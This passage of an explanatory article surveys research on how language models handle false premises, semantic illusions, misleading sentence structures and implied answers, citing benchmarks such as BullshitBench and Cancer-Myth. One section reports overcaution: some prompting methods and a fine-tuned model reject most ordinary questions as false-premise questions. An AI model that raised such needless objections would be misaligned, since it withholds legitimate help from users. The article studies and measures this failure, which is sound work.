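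The researchers tested four small models on about 8,500 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, had already been trained on this kind of task. On the 900 original pairs, they gave the same answer as humans every time, as if they understood the presupposition.

The researchers then changed the meaning of the trigger phrase but left it in the same position. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" suggests that Matt has a wetsuit. The models often still said he had one when the second half became "John's friend will bring her wetsuit", which doesn't suggest that. Before any further training, they got only 24 to 52 per cent of the altered pairs right. After training on sentences like the originals, all four scored below 4 per cent on altered pairs with "again". In one of these pairs, the models concluded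 that a woman who would "never watch Titanic again" had watched Star Wars.

Azin and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the models' answers, and found that the trigger phrase had about the same influence after its meaning had changed. They conclude that the models relied more on the phrase's position than on its content. However, Llama got over 80 per cent of one group of altered pairs right. All four models had about a billion parameters at most, which is tiny by current standards, so large chat models may not share the weakness. Testers could check this with the same method of changing a phrase's meaning while keeping its form.

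### A hundred nonsense questions

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a more recent test of how chat models handle false premises. Its second version, from 2026, has 100 questions that use real professional terms but make no sense. According to Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. Some questions mention a framework that does not exist, and others apply a real mechanism where it cannot work. One question, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the change in a company's quarterly earnings is due to its invoice fonts rather than the colours of its financial dashboards.

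Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score each reply. A reply gets two points for clear pushback, if it rejects the broken premise; one for a partial challenge, if it points out a problem but still works with the premise; and none for accepted nonsense, if it treats the question as valid. The final score is the average of the three judges' scores.

Arena, whose website ranks AI models, published results in early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

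| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |
| Alibaba | | Qwen 3.5: 78% |
| xAI | | Grok 4.20: 67% |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek V3.2: 13% |

OpenAI's score quadrupled, although Arena says that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much. Anthropic's score rose further, from a higher starting point. Size alone does not explain the differences. Qwen 3.5 pushed back six times as often as DeepSeek V3.2, even though it has 397 billion parameters and DeepSeek has 685 billion. Arena infers that developers can train this behaviour directly.

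The most recent result on the project page, from May 2026, is for the chat version of GPT-5.5. It clearly pushed back on 34 nonsense questions, partly challenged 39, and accepted 27. If only clear pushback counts as success, it failed on two-thirds of the questions. But it accepted a question's assumptions without any challenge, which is the behavior at issue here, on only about a quarter of them.

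More reasoning did not reliably help. Arena reports that it made pushback less common in most model families outside Anthropic's, and suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent reanalysis of 8,000 replies, found less harm. In 25 comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11, and made no significant difference in the other 6. Most average changes were small. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models gained 0.04 and OpenAI's lost 0.09, although models from the Chinese developer Moonshot lost 0.27.

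Orbis argues that the scoring partly explains the drop. The judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and most models write longer answers when they reason more, while Claude models write shorter ones. This is part of a broader objection that the benchmark measures style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and devised a way to score it. All three judges gave the reply zero, the same score as a reply that notices nothing wrong.

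The objection is a fair criticism of the label "detection rate", which the project's charts use for the share of clear pushback. But it doesn't explain the large differences between models. Orbis found explicit signs of detection in only about 6 per cent of the replies that the judges marked as accepted nonsense. Giving those replies partial credit would raise the averages for OpenAI and Anthropic by about 0.01 each, and no developer's by more than 0.06, while the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is almost 0.6. The true share may be higher than 6 per cent, because a search for telltale phrases misses models that noticed the problem but didn't mention it.

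Orbis also defends the scoring on the grounds that a user who receives a detailed plan based on a made-up medical concept may come away misinformed whether or not the model noticed the mistake. I find this persuasive in one of Orbis's own examples. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered that the effect was zero and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", worked out an answer, and got no marks. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but the user would have learnt less from it about what was wrong with the question.

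The AI judges may also be biased, since each comes from a developer whose models are on the list. The GPT judge rated OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. The Claude judge showed the least bias toward its own developer's models, although Claude models benefit most from the ranking.

### The cost of unnecessary pushback

Every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues examined this problem in August 2026, using four sets that contain both false-premise questions and ordinary ones. They compared having the model simply answer with several methods for catching false premises. In some methods, the model first decides whether the question contains a false assumption, and in others it lists the question's presuppositions and checks each one.

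The results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer, show how much the method matters. The false premises in this set come from common myths. Gemini 3 Flash also served as the judge, marking its own replies from 1 to 5, with top marks for fully correcting a false premise or for answering an ordinary question without unnecessary doubts. These figures are for the model working without outside documents:

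| Method | Top marks on false premises | Top marks on ordinary questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answer | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| First decide whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

The expected score, calculated here from their marks, depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13 per cent. They therefore weight the two average marks as follows:

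expected score = 0.13 × (mark on false premises) + 0.87 × (mark on ordinary questions).

They conclude that simply answering is the best method overall, because methods that do better on false premises do worse on ordinary questions. The second row suggests that this trade-off is sometimes smaller. With a prompt tuned on both kinds of question, the model fully corrected 21 more myths in every hundred, and its expected score was practically the same as for simply answering. The last method's results also varied with the evidence available. When Gemini could search the web, it stopped rejecting ordinary questions but fully corrected only 28 per cent of the myths.

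Training can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on false-premise questions about cancer and ordinary questions about other subjects. The model then treated every ordinary question about cancer in the test as if it had a false premise, probably because it had learnt to reject any question about cancer.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check individual presuppositions from Cancer-Myth, it rejected 96 per cent of the false ones but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. On simpler facts from the database Wikidata, the figures were 94 and 76 per cent. So the same model let most false premises pass when answering questions, but rejected most of the true ones from Cancer-Myth when checking them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model always presumes a text is correct.

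Even a fairly good checker raises many false alarms when few questions have false premises. Suppose that users ask 1,000 questions, of which 130 have a false premise and 870 do not, and that each question has one presupposition to check. At the better, Wikidata rates, the model catches 93.7 per cent of the 130, or about 122. It also wrongly objects to 23.7 per cent of the 870, or about 206. The share of its objections that are justified is

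122 / (122 + 206) ≈ 37 per cent.

At the Cancer-Myth rates, the model would make about 125 justified objections and 600 unjustified ones, so only 17 per cent would be right. A checker that caught 122 of the 130 false premises would have to accept at least 86 per cent of the true ones for most of its objections to be justified.

Real questions often have more than one presupposition, which gives the model more chances to object wrongly. If a question has three true presuppositions, and the model accepts each with a probability of 0.763 independently of the others, it would accept all three only 44 per cent of the time (0.763³) and object to more than half of such questions.

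These results depend on the 13 per cent estimate, which is rough because it comes from only 100 questions. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in fields like medicine and law, where users know less. The expected score also counts a missed myth as no worse than an unnecessary correction, which is debatable when the subject is cancer. Even so, the weakest method in the table would beat simply answering only if about 60 per cent of questions had false premises or, at 13 per cent, if marks on those questions counted about ten times as much.

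## Errors that readers overlook or silently repair

If a plane crashes on the border between two countries, where should the survivors be buried? People who hear this old trick question often name one of the countries or suggest the passengers' home towns. A strictly literal reading would prevent this mistake, because survivors are alive.

Missing an error is therefore often the reverse of literal reading. In each of these sentences, readers tend to take away something other than what the words say:

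| Sentence | What the words mean | What readers usually take them to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Where should the survivors be buried?" | Where to bury the people who lived | Where to bury the people who died |
| "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" | Which strip has a cat called Snoopy (none, because Snoopy is a dog) | Which strip Snoopy appears in (*Peanuts*) |
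| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | People may ignore any head injury, however trivial | People should not ignore any head injury, however trivial |

The last sentence, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", is the hardest to work out. "No mission is too dangerous to be attempted" means that people may attempt every mission, however dangerous. By the same grammar, the last sentence means that people may ignore every head injury, however trivial. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) notes that people overwhelmingly take it to mean the opposite, that they should ignore no head injury, which is the only sensible advice.

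A reader asked which comic strip features Snoopy the cat may answer "Peanuts" after skimming past the word "cat", or after reading it and silently replacing it with "dog". The answer is the same in both cases, but only the replacement is a repair.

Psychologists use the term "semantic illusions" for mistakes like the one about Snoopy. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it more broadly, for any wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same question or another question that depends on the same fact. This definition rules out ignorance as the cause, but it also covers wrong answers to questions that contain no error.

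### Why a missing "to" invites repair

The noisy-channel model explains repair as a sensible response to the fact that people make slips. A listener receives only words, and has to judge which message most probably led to them. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, write this as

P(message | words) ∝ P(message) × P(words | message).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely the speaker was to mean this message, judged before hearing the words. The second is the chance that someone who meant it would produce these words, either correctly or through a slip. The listener multiplies the two for each candidate message and compares the results.

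"The mother gave the candle the daughter" and "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" both literally mean that the candle received the daughter. Each is one word away from a sensible sentence, because the first seems to be missing a "to" and the second seems to have an extra one.

The example below uses invented numbers. In it, the speaker had one of only two messages in mind, and the sensible one is 999 times as likely as the absurd one. Speakers in the example wrongly drop a "to" once in 100 sentences but wrongly add one only once in 5,000.

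| Words received | Candidate message | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gave the candle the daughter" | Daughter gets candle ("to" dropped) | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 91% |
| | Candle gets daughter (no slip) | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00099 | 9% |
| "gave the daughter to the candle" | Daughter gets candle ("to" added) | 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.00020 | 17% |
| | Candle gets daughter (no slip) | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00099 | 83% |

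The two sentences are equally absurd and have the same priors, so they differ only in how likely the slip is. A speaker can easily leave out a word that belongs in a sentence, but is much less likely to add this particular word in this place. So the listener should repair the first sentence and take the second literally.

People show the same asymmetry, and they adjust to the speaker. In experiments that Wu and Cai review, listeners repaired more sentences when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, as if they expected more slips. In the invented example, if the listener thinks that a learner of English adds a stray "to" once in 1,000 sentences, the probability that the second sentence needs repair rises from 17 to 50 per cent. The accent made no difference when a repair needed two changes, such as turning a passive sentence into an active one. Readers also learn which slips to expect.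 After seeing phrases with exchanged words, such as "in the time of nick", they were more likely to read "the oven cleaned the grandmother" as "the grandmother cleaned the oven".

*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) offers evidence for the same account of sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. The account also fits the question about burying survivors. Questions about burial are nearly always about the dead, so "survivors" looks like a slip. But the Bayesian model only describes which conclusion would be reasonable, and a reader who skimmed the words could reach the same conclusion.

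### The first chat models

Cai, Duan and colleagues tested such sentences in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023). They used a December 2022 version of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They presented each of 20 items 1,000 times and asked, for instance, whether the daughter had received something or someone.

ChatGPT repaired 92 per cent of the implausible sentences that seemed to lack a "to" and 56 per cent of those that seemed to have an extra one. People also repair missing words more often than extra ones. ChatGPT therefore set the literal meaning aside in most cases, less than a year before Zhou and colleagues described it as a literal reader. Vicuna's figures were 54 and 47 per cent, which did not differ reliably. Vicuna also gave non-literal answers for 37 per cent of the plausible sentences, compared with 3 per cent for ChatGPT,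 so much of its apparent repair was probably misreading.

Cai and colleagues also asked trivia questions in which one word was right, slightly wrong or very wrong, such as calling Snoopy a dog, a cat or a mouse. They told the models to say "wrong" if they detected an error, and gave an example. ChatGPT said "wrong" to 13 per cent of the slightly wrong questions and 17 per cent of the very wrong ones, and Vicuna to about 2 per cent of each.

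The researchers emphasise the gap between 13 and 17 per cent, because people also miss more errors when the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when they left out examples published in earlier papers. It seems more important that ChatGPT let more than four in five errors pass even when explicitly invited to object. It may not have known some of the facts, but we can't tell from these figures.

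In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) checked whether models that overlooked an error in a question knew the correct fact. Freelancers who did not know the study's purpose wrote 50 new questions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, or which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without comment, the researchers reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as a semantic illusion only if the model then said Barcelona.

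Davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, corrected 18 per cent of the questions and gave the expected wrong answer to 72 per cent. ChatGPT corrected 74 per cent and GPT-4 corrected 88 per cent. People corrected 26 per cent and gave the expected wrong answer to 64 per cent, although the researchers did not check whether each person knew the relevant facts. By this measure, GPT-4 was much more likely than people to correct a mistake.

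Davinci-003 could find many of the errors it had overlooked. When the researchers asked it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, it corrected 54 per cent of the questions. With ten or more solved examples in the prompt, it corrected over 64 per cent. But like BullshitBench, the test included no sound questions, so it could not measure how often the model objected unnecessarily.

ChatGPT's 74 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 13 to 17 per cent that Cai and colleagues found. The replies each study allowed may explain part of the difference. Hagendorff and colleagues let models write freely, so ChatGPT could name Gaudí and mention Barcelona in the same sentence. Cai and colleagues made it choose between answering and saying "wrong", and a model trained to be helpful might be more likely to answer. The questions and the versions of ChatGPT also differed.

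Hagendorff and colleagues also argue for letting small slips pass, because checking every sentence word by word would hinder the rapid turn-taking that human conversation depends on.

### What models make of the head-injury sentence

Zhang and colleagues tested four older models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, without asking them any questions. They measured surprisal, which is higher the less likely a model finds a word in its context:

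surprisal = −log P(word | context).

They also measured perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal over a whole sentence. If a model misreads the head-injury sentence as people do, it should score that sentence as more natural than "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people reject. RoBERTa and GPT-3 did so on surprisal, but no model did on perplexity.

This doesn't mean that the other models interpret the text literally. When Zhang and colleagues added a "not" to such sentences, the models tended to prefer the versions that make no sense to the ones that do, so they had apparently not worked out the literal meaning. The researchers recommend more direct tests, such as asking for a paraphrase.

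Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, followed the head-injury sentence with the question "Can you ignore head injuries?", to which the literal answer is yes. On this kind of sentence, people gave the literal answer 28 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.

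Here the strongest models were more literal than people, which the researchers counted as success. But the people had a harder task, because they saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. The score may also reflect something other than literal reading. Gemma-1B, a tiny model, scored 65 per cent, although it got fewer than half right on other sentences that GPT-5 almost always understood. If the literal answer was usually "yes", as it was in the printed example, a model that tended to answer "yes" would score well without following the negatives.

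Another of their sentences was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers at first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted, then have to revise this when they reach "ran". When asked whether the man hunted the deer, only 13 per cent of people said no, the answer marked correct for this type of sentence. GPT-5 said no 32 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 87 per cent with more.

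But people who say yes may not have misread the grammar. Only 19 per cent answered no even when the sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which is hard to misread. Most seem to have inferred that a man hunting near a deer is hunting that deer. The text leaves this open, so their mistake was inferring too much. GPT-5 made this mistake much less often when it reasoned more.

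### Reading while doing sums

People rely more on what is plausible when they are busy. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models do the same. It uses sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asks whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The correct answer is no, but a reader who repairs the sentence will say yes.

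Each model read the sentences in three forms. In the first, the sentence stood alone. In the second, arithmetic interrupted it, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and the model could ignore the numbers. In the third, the model had to solve the sums as well. The second form matters because a model might do worse simply because the text is a mess. The researchers then calculated how far the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences:

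effect of the sums = (accuracy on plausible − accuracy on implausible, with sums) − (the same difference, without sums).

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed this effect in four of the six kinds of sentence, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 relied on plausibility whenever numbers interrupted the text, whether or not they had to add them up, so the interruption rather than the addition may explain their results. In a group of 14 people, which the researchers thought too small for statistical tests, the gap grew by 3.9 percentage points, from 2.5 for clean sentences to 6.4 for sentences with sums.

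The three affected models most often misread sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy", and GPT-4o also had trouble with passives. Without the small grammatical words, "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail" describe ordinary events. The models seem to have relied on the order of the main words and on what usually happens.

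Emura and Sugawara call this rational inference, the noisy-channel explanation, but they leave open whether shallow reading would explain it equally well. Repairing a stray "to" or "for" fits the noisy-channel explanation because the speaker would have made only one slip. GPT-4o's trouble with passives fits less well because the speaker would have had to add both "was" and "by". Shallow reading that skips small words would explain both the repairs and the trouble with passives.

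Models also tend to answer "yes", and here "yes" was often the answer that fit the repaired text. But the three affected models also relied more on plausibility when the correct answer was "yes", so this tendency can't fully explain the errors.

The study excluded sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" because every model scored below 80 per cent on at least one version of them, even without arithmetic. These sentences are the most tempting to repair by adding the missing "to". The low scores suggest that models much newer than the first ChatGPT still tend to repair them, although the researchers did not analyse those errors.

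### The apple that Megan did not eat

Errors can also lie in how one sentence connects with another. In a short Dutch story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. "Again" presupposes that she ate one before, but the only earlier apple is the one she did not eat. People still read such endings faster when the earlier text contains the word "apple", an effect psychologists call a coherence illusion.

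Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave such stories to ten language models, six of them trained mainly for Dutch. They measured how surprising each model found the final "apple" after four different beginnings:

| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | Does "again" fit? | Surprise at "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | Yes | Lowest |
| Apple | Pear | Yes | Second lowest |
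| Pear | Apple | No | Second highest |
| Pear | Pear | No | Highest |

All the models followed this order. The uneaten apple made the incoherent ending less surprising, as it does for people. The models were keeping some track of what happened, not just finding any word more likely after it had appeared once. The two middle rows each mention one apple, and the models found the ending less surprising when Megan had eaten it, even though the uneaten apple came closer to the end of the story. In stories with "too" in place of "again", the Dutch models found the two middle versions about equally surprising.

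The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the version of the story from the internal state of a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2. It was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and mostly confused the coherent versions with the one in which Megan ate the pear and left the apple. When the researchers switched off 25 attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier words, surprise changed in every version except the one without any apple. So the same heads appear to help with both true and false connections.

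The models had at most about 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not ask them whether Megan had eaten an apple before. A model can assign a high probability to a word and still answer such a question correctly.

### Odd sentences and real nonsense

A sentence that looks like a mistake may make sense in the right context. "The building bounced through the party" could describe someone at a costume party dressed as a building. A reader who repairs the sentence loses that meaning. Olsen and Padó (2026) call such sentences anomalous. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, they tested whether models can distinguish them from nonsense that has no meaning in any context.

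In one study, researchers took 200 odd or impossible sentences from five collections and had two small models, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, write a setting for each. People then rated how much sense the sentences made, from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from about 3.9 without a setting to 5.3 with Phi's and 5.4 with Llama's. Phi's settings raised the rating 72.7 per cent of the time and Llama's 76.4 per cent. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own, but it made nearly full sense with Llama's setting, in which lightning made the figures in a portrait seem to run. Neither model could write a setting that made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

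To write these settings, the models had to keep the strange wording and find a situation that fitted it. Some settings went too far, however. For "Small bush wins no more", one model justified the sentence by inventing a poker colloquialism, of which the researchers found no trace online.

When the models rated sentences without a setting, they gave much lower ratings than people did. Llama most often gave a 1 and Phi a 2. Models that presume a sentence is correct would probably have rated them higher. The comparison is rough, because only two people rated each sentence with each setting, and their agreement was weak. They also alternated between sentences with and without a setting, which may have prompted them to imagine settings of their own. Still, the models could make sense of many sentences that they would have dismissed if asked only for a rating.

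### Old riddles with new wording

In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees the boy says, "I can't operate on him. He's my son." The surgeon is his mother. If a tester changes the story so that "the surgeon, who is the boy's father," says this, the text gives the answer. A model that replies "his mother" has answered the original riddle instead of the one it was given.

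*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests this weakness on a larger scale, using 149 altered versions of 25 famous logic puzzles and eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often repeated memorised solutions or reasoning that no longer fitted the puzzle.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which need an inventive reading, with questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9 per cent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the lookalikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on most of the lookalikes, but each of the other eight still looked for a clever answer on more than a third of them.

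Memorisation explains part of the gap. Some models could reproduce up to 43 per cent of the genuine riddles almost word for word, and models that had memorised more riddles also solved more (a correlation of 0.88). The 84.9 per cent therefore overstates how well the models reason about riddles, and the gap overstates how much worse they reason about plain questions. But a model that has only memorised an answer should still detect when the question is different.

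Under the noisy-channel model, a language model should give the usual solution to an altered riddle only when the change is plausibly a slip, since a user who mistypes a famous riddle probably wants that solution. People often drop a "to", but hardly anyone writes "who is the boy's father" by accident. Giving the usual solution to that question is therefore a mistake, even if the language model strongly expects the old riddle. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it answered "Presley" to the question about an actor's son named Elvis.

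### Two senses of "face value"

A model that answers "Peanuts" to the question about Snoopy the cat goes along with the question but does not read it literally, because it answers as if one of the words were different. Zhou and colleagues attributed to chatbots both relying on literal meaning and presuming that the question is correct, as though the two habits went together. For a reader who knows that Snoopy is a dog, they conflict, because reading "cat" literally reveals the mistake.

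Davinci-003 tended to go along with the question, while GPT-4 tended not to. Some of GPT-5's answers about head injuries fit a literal reading, but ChatGPT's answers about candles and most models' answers to altered riddles do not. These models often answered the expected sentence instead of the one they received. Telling a model to be less literal would make this worse, because the problem is a failure to take text at face value. A model that repairs a question could state its reading, for example "*Peanuts*, if you mean Snoopy the dog", so that the user can object if the odd word was intended.

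## Replies that imply an answer without stating it

In the exchange about fingerprints, the reply "I wore gloves" is an ordinary sentence and may well be true, but someone who understands only its literal meaning won't know whether the speaker left fingerprints. If chatbots rely on literal meaning, as Zhou and colleagues concluded, they should do badly on replies like this one.

### From "I wore gloves" to "no"

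A hearer needs several kinds of knowledge to work out that the answer is no:

| Step | What the hearer concludes | Knowledge used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speaker had gloves on at some time in the past | English words and grammar |
| 2 | He had them on during the event in question, such as a burglary | People usually answer about the occasion they were asked about |
| 3 | His reply is neither yes nor no, but it should help to settle the question | Cooperative speakers say relevant things |
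| 4 | He probably left no fingerprints | Bare fingertips leave prints, and gloves cover them |
| 5 | He wants the hearer to conclude this, so he means "no" | He can expect the hearer to know about gloves too |

A hearer can go wrong at each step. Someone who doesn't know where fingerprints come from can't complete step 4. Someone who stops after step 1 is reading literally and should say that the speaker hasn't answered the question. Neither hearer has reason to conclude that the answer is yes.

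A language model might also answer "no" by a shortcut, if gloves and missing fingerprints often occur together in its training data. Testers could check for this by changing the reply to "I took my gloves off", which uses almost the same words but suggests "yes".

### A test with two answers

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 such exchanges. In one, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." They scored most models by log-probability and tried six wordings of each exchange, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Five people also judged each exchange and were right 86.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

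| Further training | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere Command | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| A new instruction for each example | ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

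Without examples in the prompt, the best base models of each family scored between 51 and 61 per cent. Models trained on a new instruction for each training example did best, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that this kind of instruction tuning matters for understanding implied answers. Their best evidence is a pair of Cohere models that differ only in this training. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1 per cent and the tuned one 75.4. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker because the company has not published how it trained them.

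Without examples, however, the two Cohere models scored less than two points apart. To test whether the solved examples had taught the tuned model something about implied answers, the researchers gave it examples with random answers. Its accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the examples mainly showed it what form of answer to give. A low score without examples may therefore partly reflect confusion about the task.

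The type of tuning may also matter less than this test suggests. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 14 pragmatics tasks with 28,000 questions in total. Flan-T5, which did poorly in Ruis and colleagues' test, came close to human scores on many of these tasks and far outperformed the untuned T5. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 were only slightly better than the base versions. Many of the questions came from existing language datasets, so they may have resembled the tasks Flan-T5 was trained on.

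GPT-4 scored 86.5 per cent, reaching the human average, when its five examples included written reasoning. In one exchange, the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered "You can't rely on it." The intended answer is yes, there is a bus, but it is unreliable. GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings without the reasoning and right in five of the six with it.

The literal meaning of "You can't rely on it" favours yes, because the reply takes for granted that there is a bus. GPT-4's original mistake was therefore not a literal reading. It seems to have inferred a no because the reply was discouraging. "I have to work" literally means neither yes nor no, so a model that gets it wrong has not chosen the literal meaning either. The test measures how often models miss an implied answer, but not whether they do so by reading literally.

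Ruis and colleagues also compared replies that imply much the same thing anywhere, such as "Some", with replies that depend on the situation. For example, "I've gotta get up early" means no when the question is "Want to stay for a nightcap?" The reply about gloves is also of this second kind. Both people and models often did worse on the second kind. GPT-4 did better than Cohere's tuned model mostly on the first kind, and the two models were about equally accurate on the second.

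### What models choose when they are wrong

To show whether a model's mistakes are literal, a test needs a literal wrong answer and at least one other wrong answer. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) did this with short stories in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. In one story, Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards the full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The options are that she wants him to take the garbage out, wants to know his plans (the literal answer), wants him to bring his friends over, or wants him to spend more time with the family.

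The questions covered polite lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes and replies that break one of Grice's maxims. A seventh task asked whether two sentences made a coherent story and had no literal option. The researchers compared seven models with 374 people.

The smallest GPT models chose more or less at random. Two slightly more capable models, a small Flan-T5 and the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, preferred the literal option. Davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, usually chose the correct option, sometimes the literal one and rarely the others. People showed the same pattern but chose the literal option less often.

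Literal errors can therefore be a sign of progress. A model has to understand a sentence to pick its literal meaning from a list, and the models that answered at random apparently didn't understand it. A model whose mistakes are mostly literal also resembles people, who normally choose the literal meaning when they miss the intended one.

In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues described GPT-4 as a literal reader. The same month, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) found that it rarely chose literal meanings. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, uses 200 dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. In one, a runaway called Wei lets slip that she "sneaked out" of her home. When someone notices, she claims she meant "skated out", which uses the same Chinese character. The correct option is that she is covering up her slip, and the literal one is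 that she left on skates.

GPT-4 got 94 per cent of the 200 dialogues right, so it chose the literal meaning in at most 12. Ten students who answered a sample of 32 questions averaged 93.1 per cent. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent right, so it fits the description of chatbots as literal readers better than GPT-4 does. But two of the weaker models, each with 13 billion parameters, were not especially literal. They were more often distracted by options that mentioned other details of the scene.

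Models can also find implied meanings that aren't there. Sravanthi and colleagues describe a dialogue in which one speaker calls a book "a quick, entertaining read" and the other replies, "True, Reading the book is a fun little jog." The largest Llama 2 model classified this reply as sarcastic disagreement. It also interpreted "I have reservations at the new French place", an answer to a question about dinner plans, as a conditional yes. But when a hotel guest complained of being "knee-deep in cockroaches", the same model rejected the assumption that the room was unhygienic.

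A model can be as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. On one task, people and Llama 2 were about equally accurate at classifying indirect answers when given a hint about the implied meaning. But people's answers agreed more with the correct answers (0.75) than with the model's (0.55), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Error rate and type of error

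"Most of the model's errors are literal" is easy to mistake for "the model usually reads literally". Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90 per cent accuracy, and 79 per cent of its errors are literal. It makes 10 errors, and about 8 of them are literal:

literal answers in 100 = (100 − accuracy in per cent) × literal share of errors = 10 × 0.79 ≈ 8.

It therefore avoids the literal meaning in 92 of 100 questions. The next table compares it with two other invented models:

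| Accuracy | Literal share of errors | Literal answers in 100 | Other wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 79% | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 50% | 20 | 20 |

The most accurate model gives the fewest literal answers but has the highest literal share, which is the share of a model's mistakes that are literal. This share can rise as a model improves because careless mistakes may disappear faster than literal ones. The share is useful for deciding what to fix, but the number of literal answers is a better measure of how literally a model interprets text.

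### Farewells and refusals in four Indian languages

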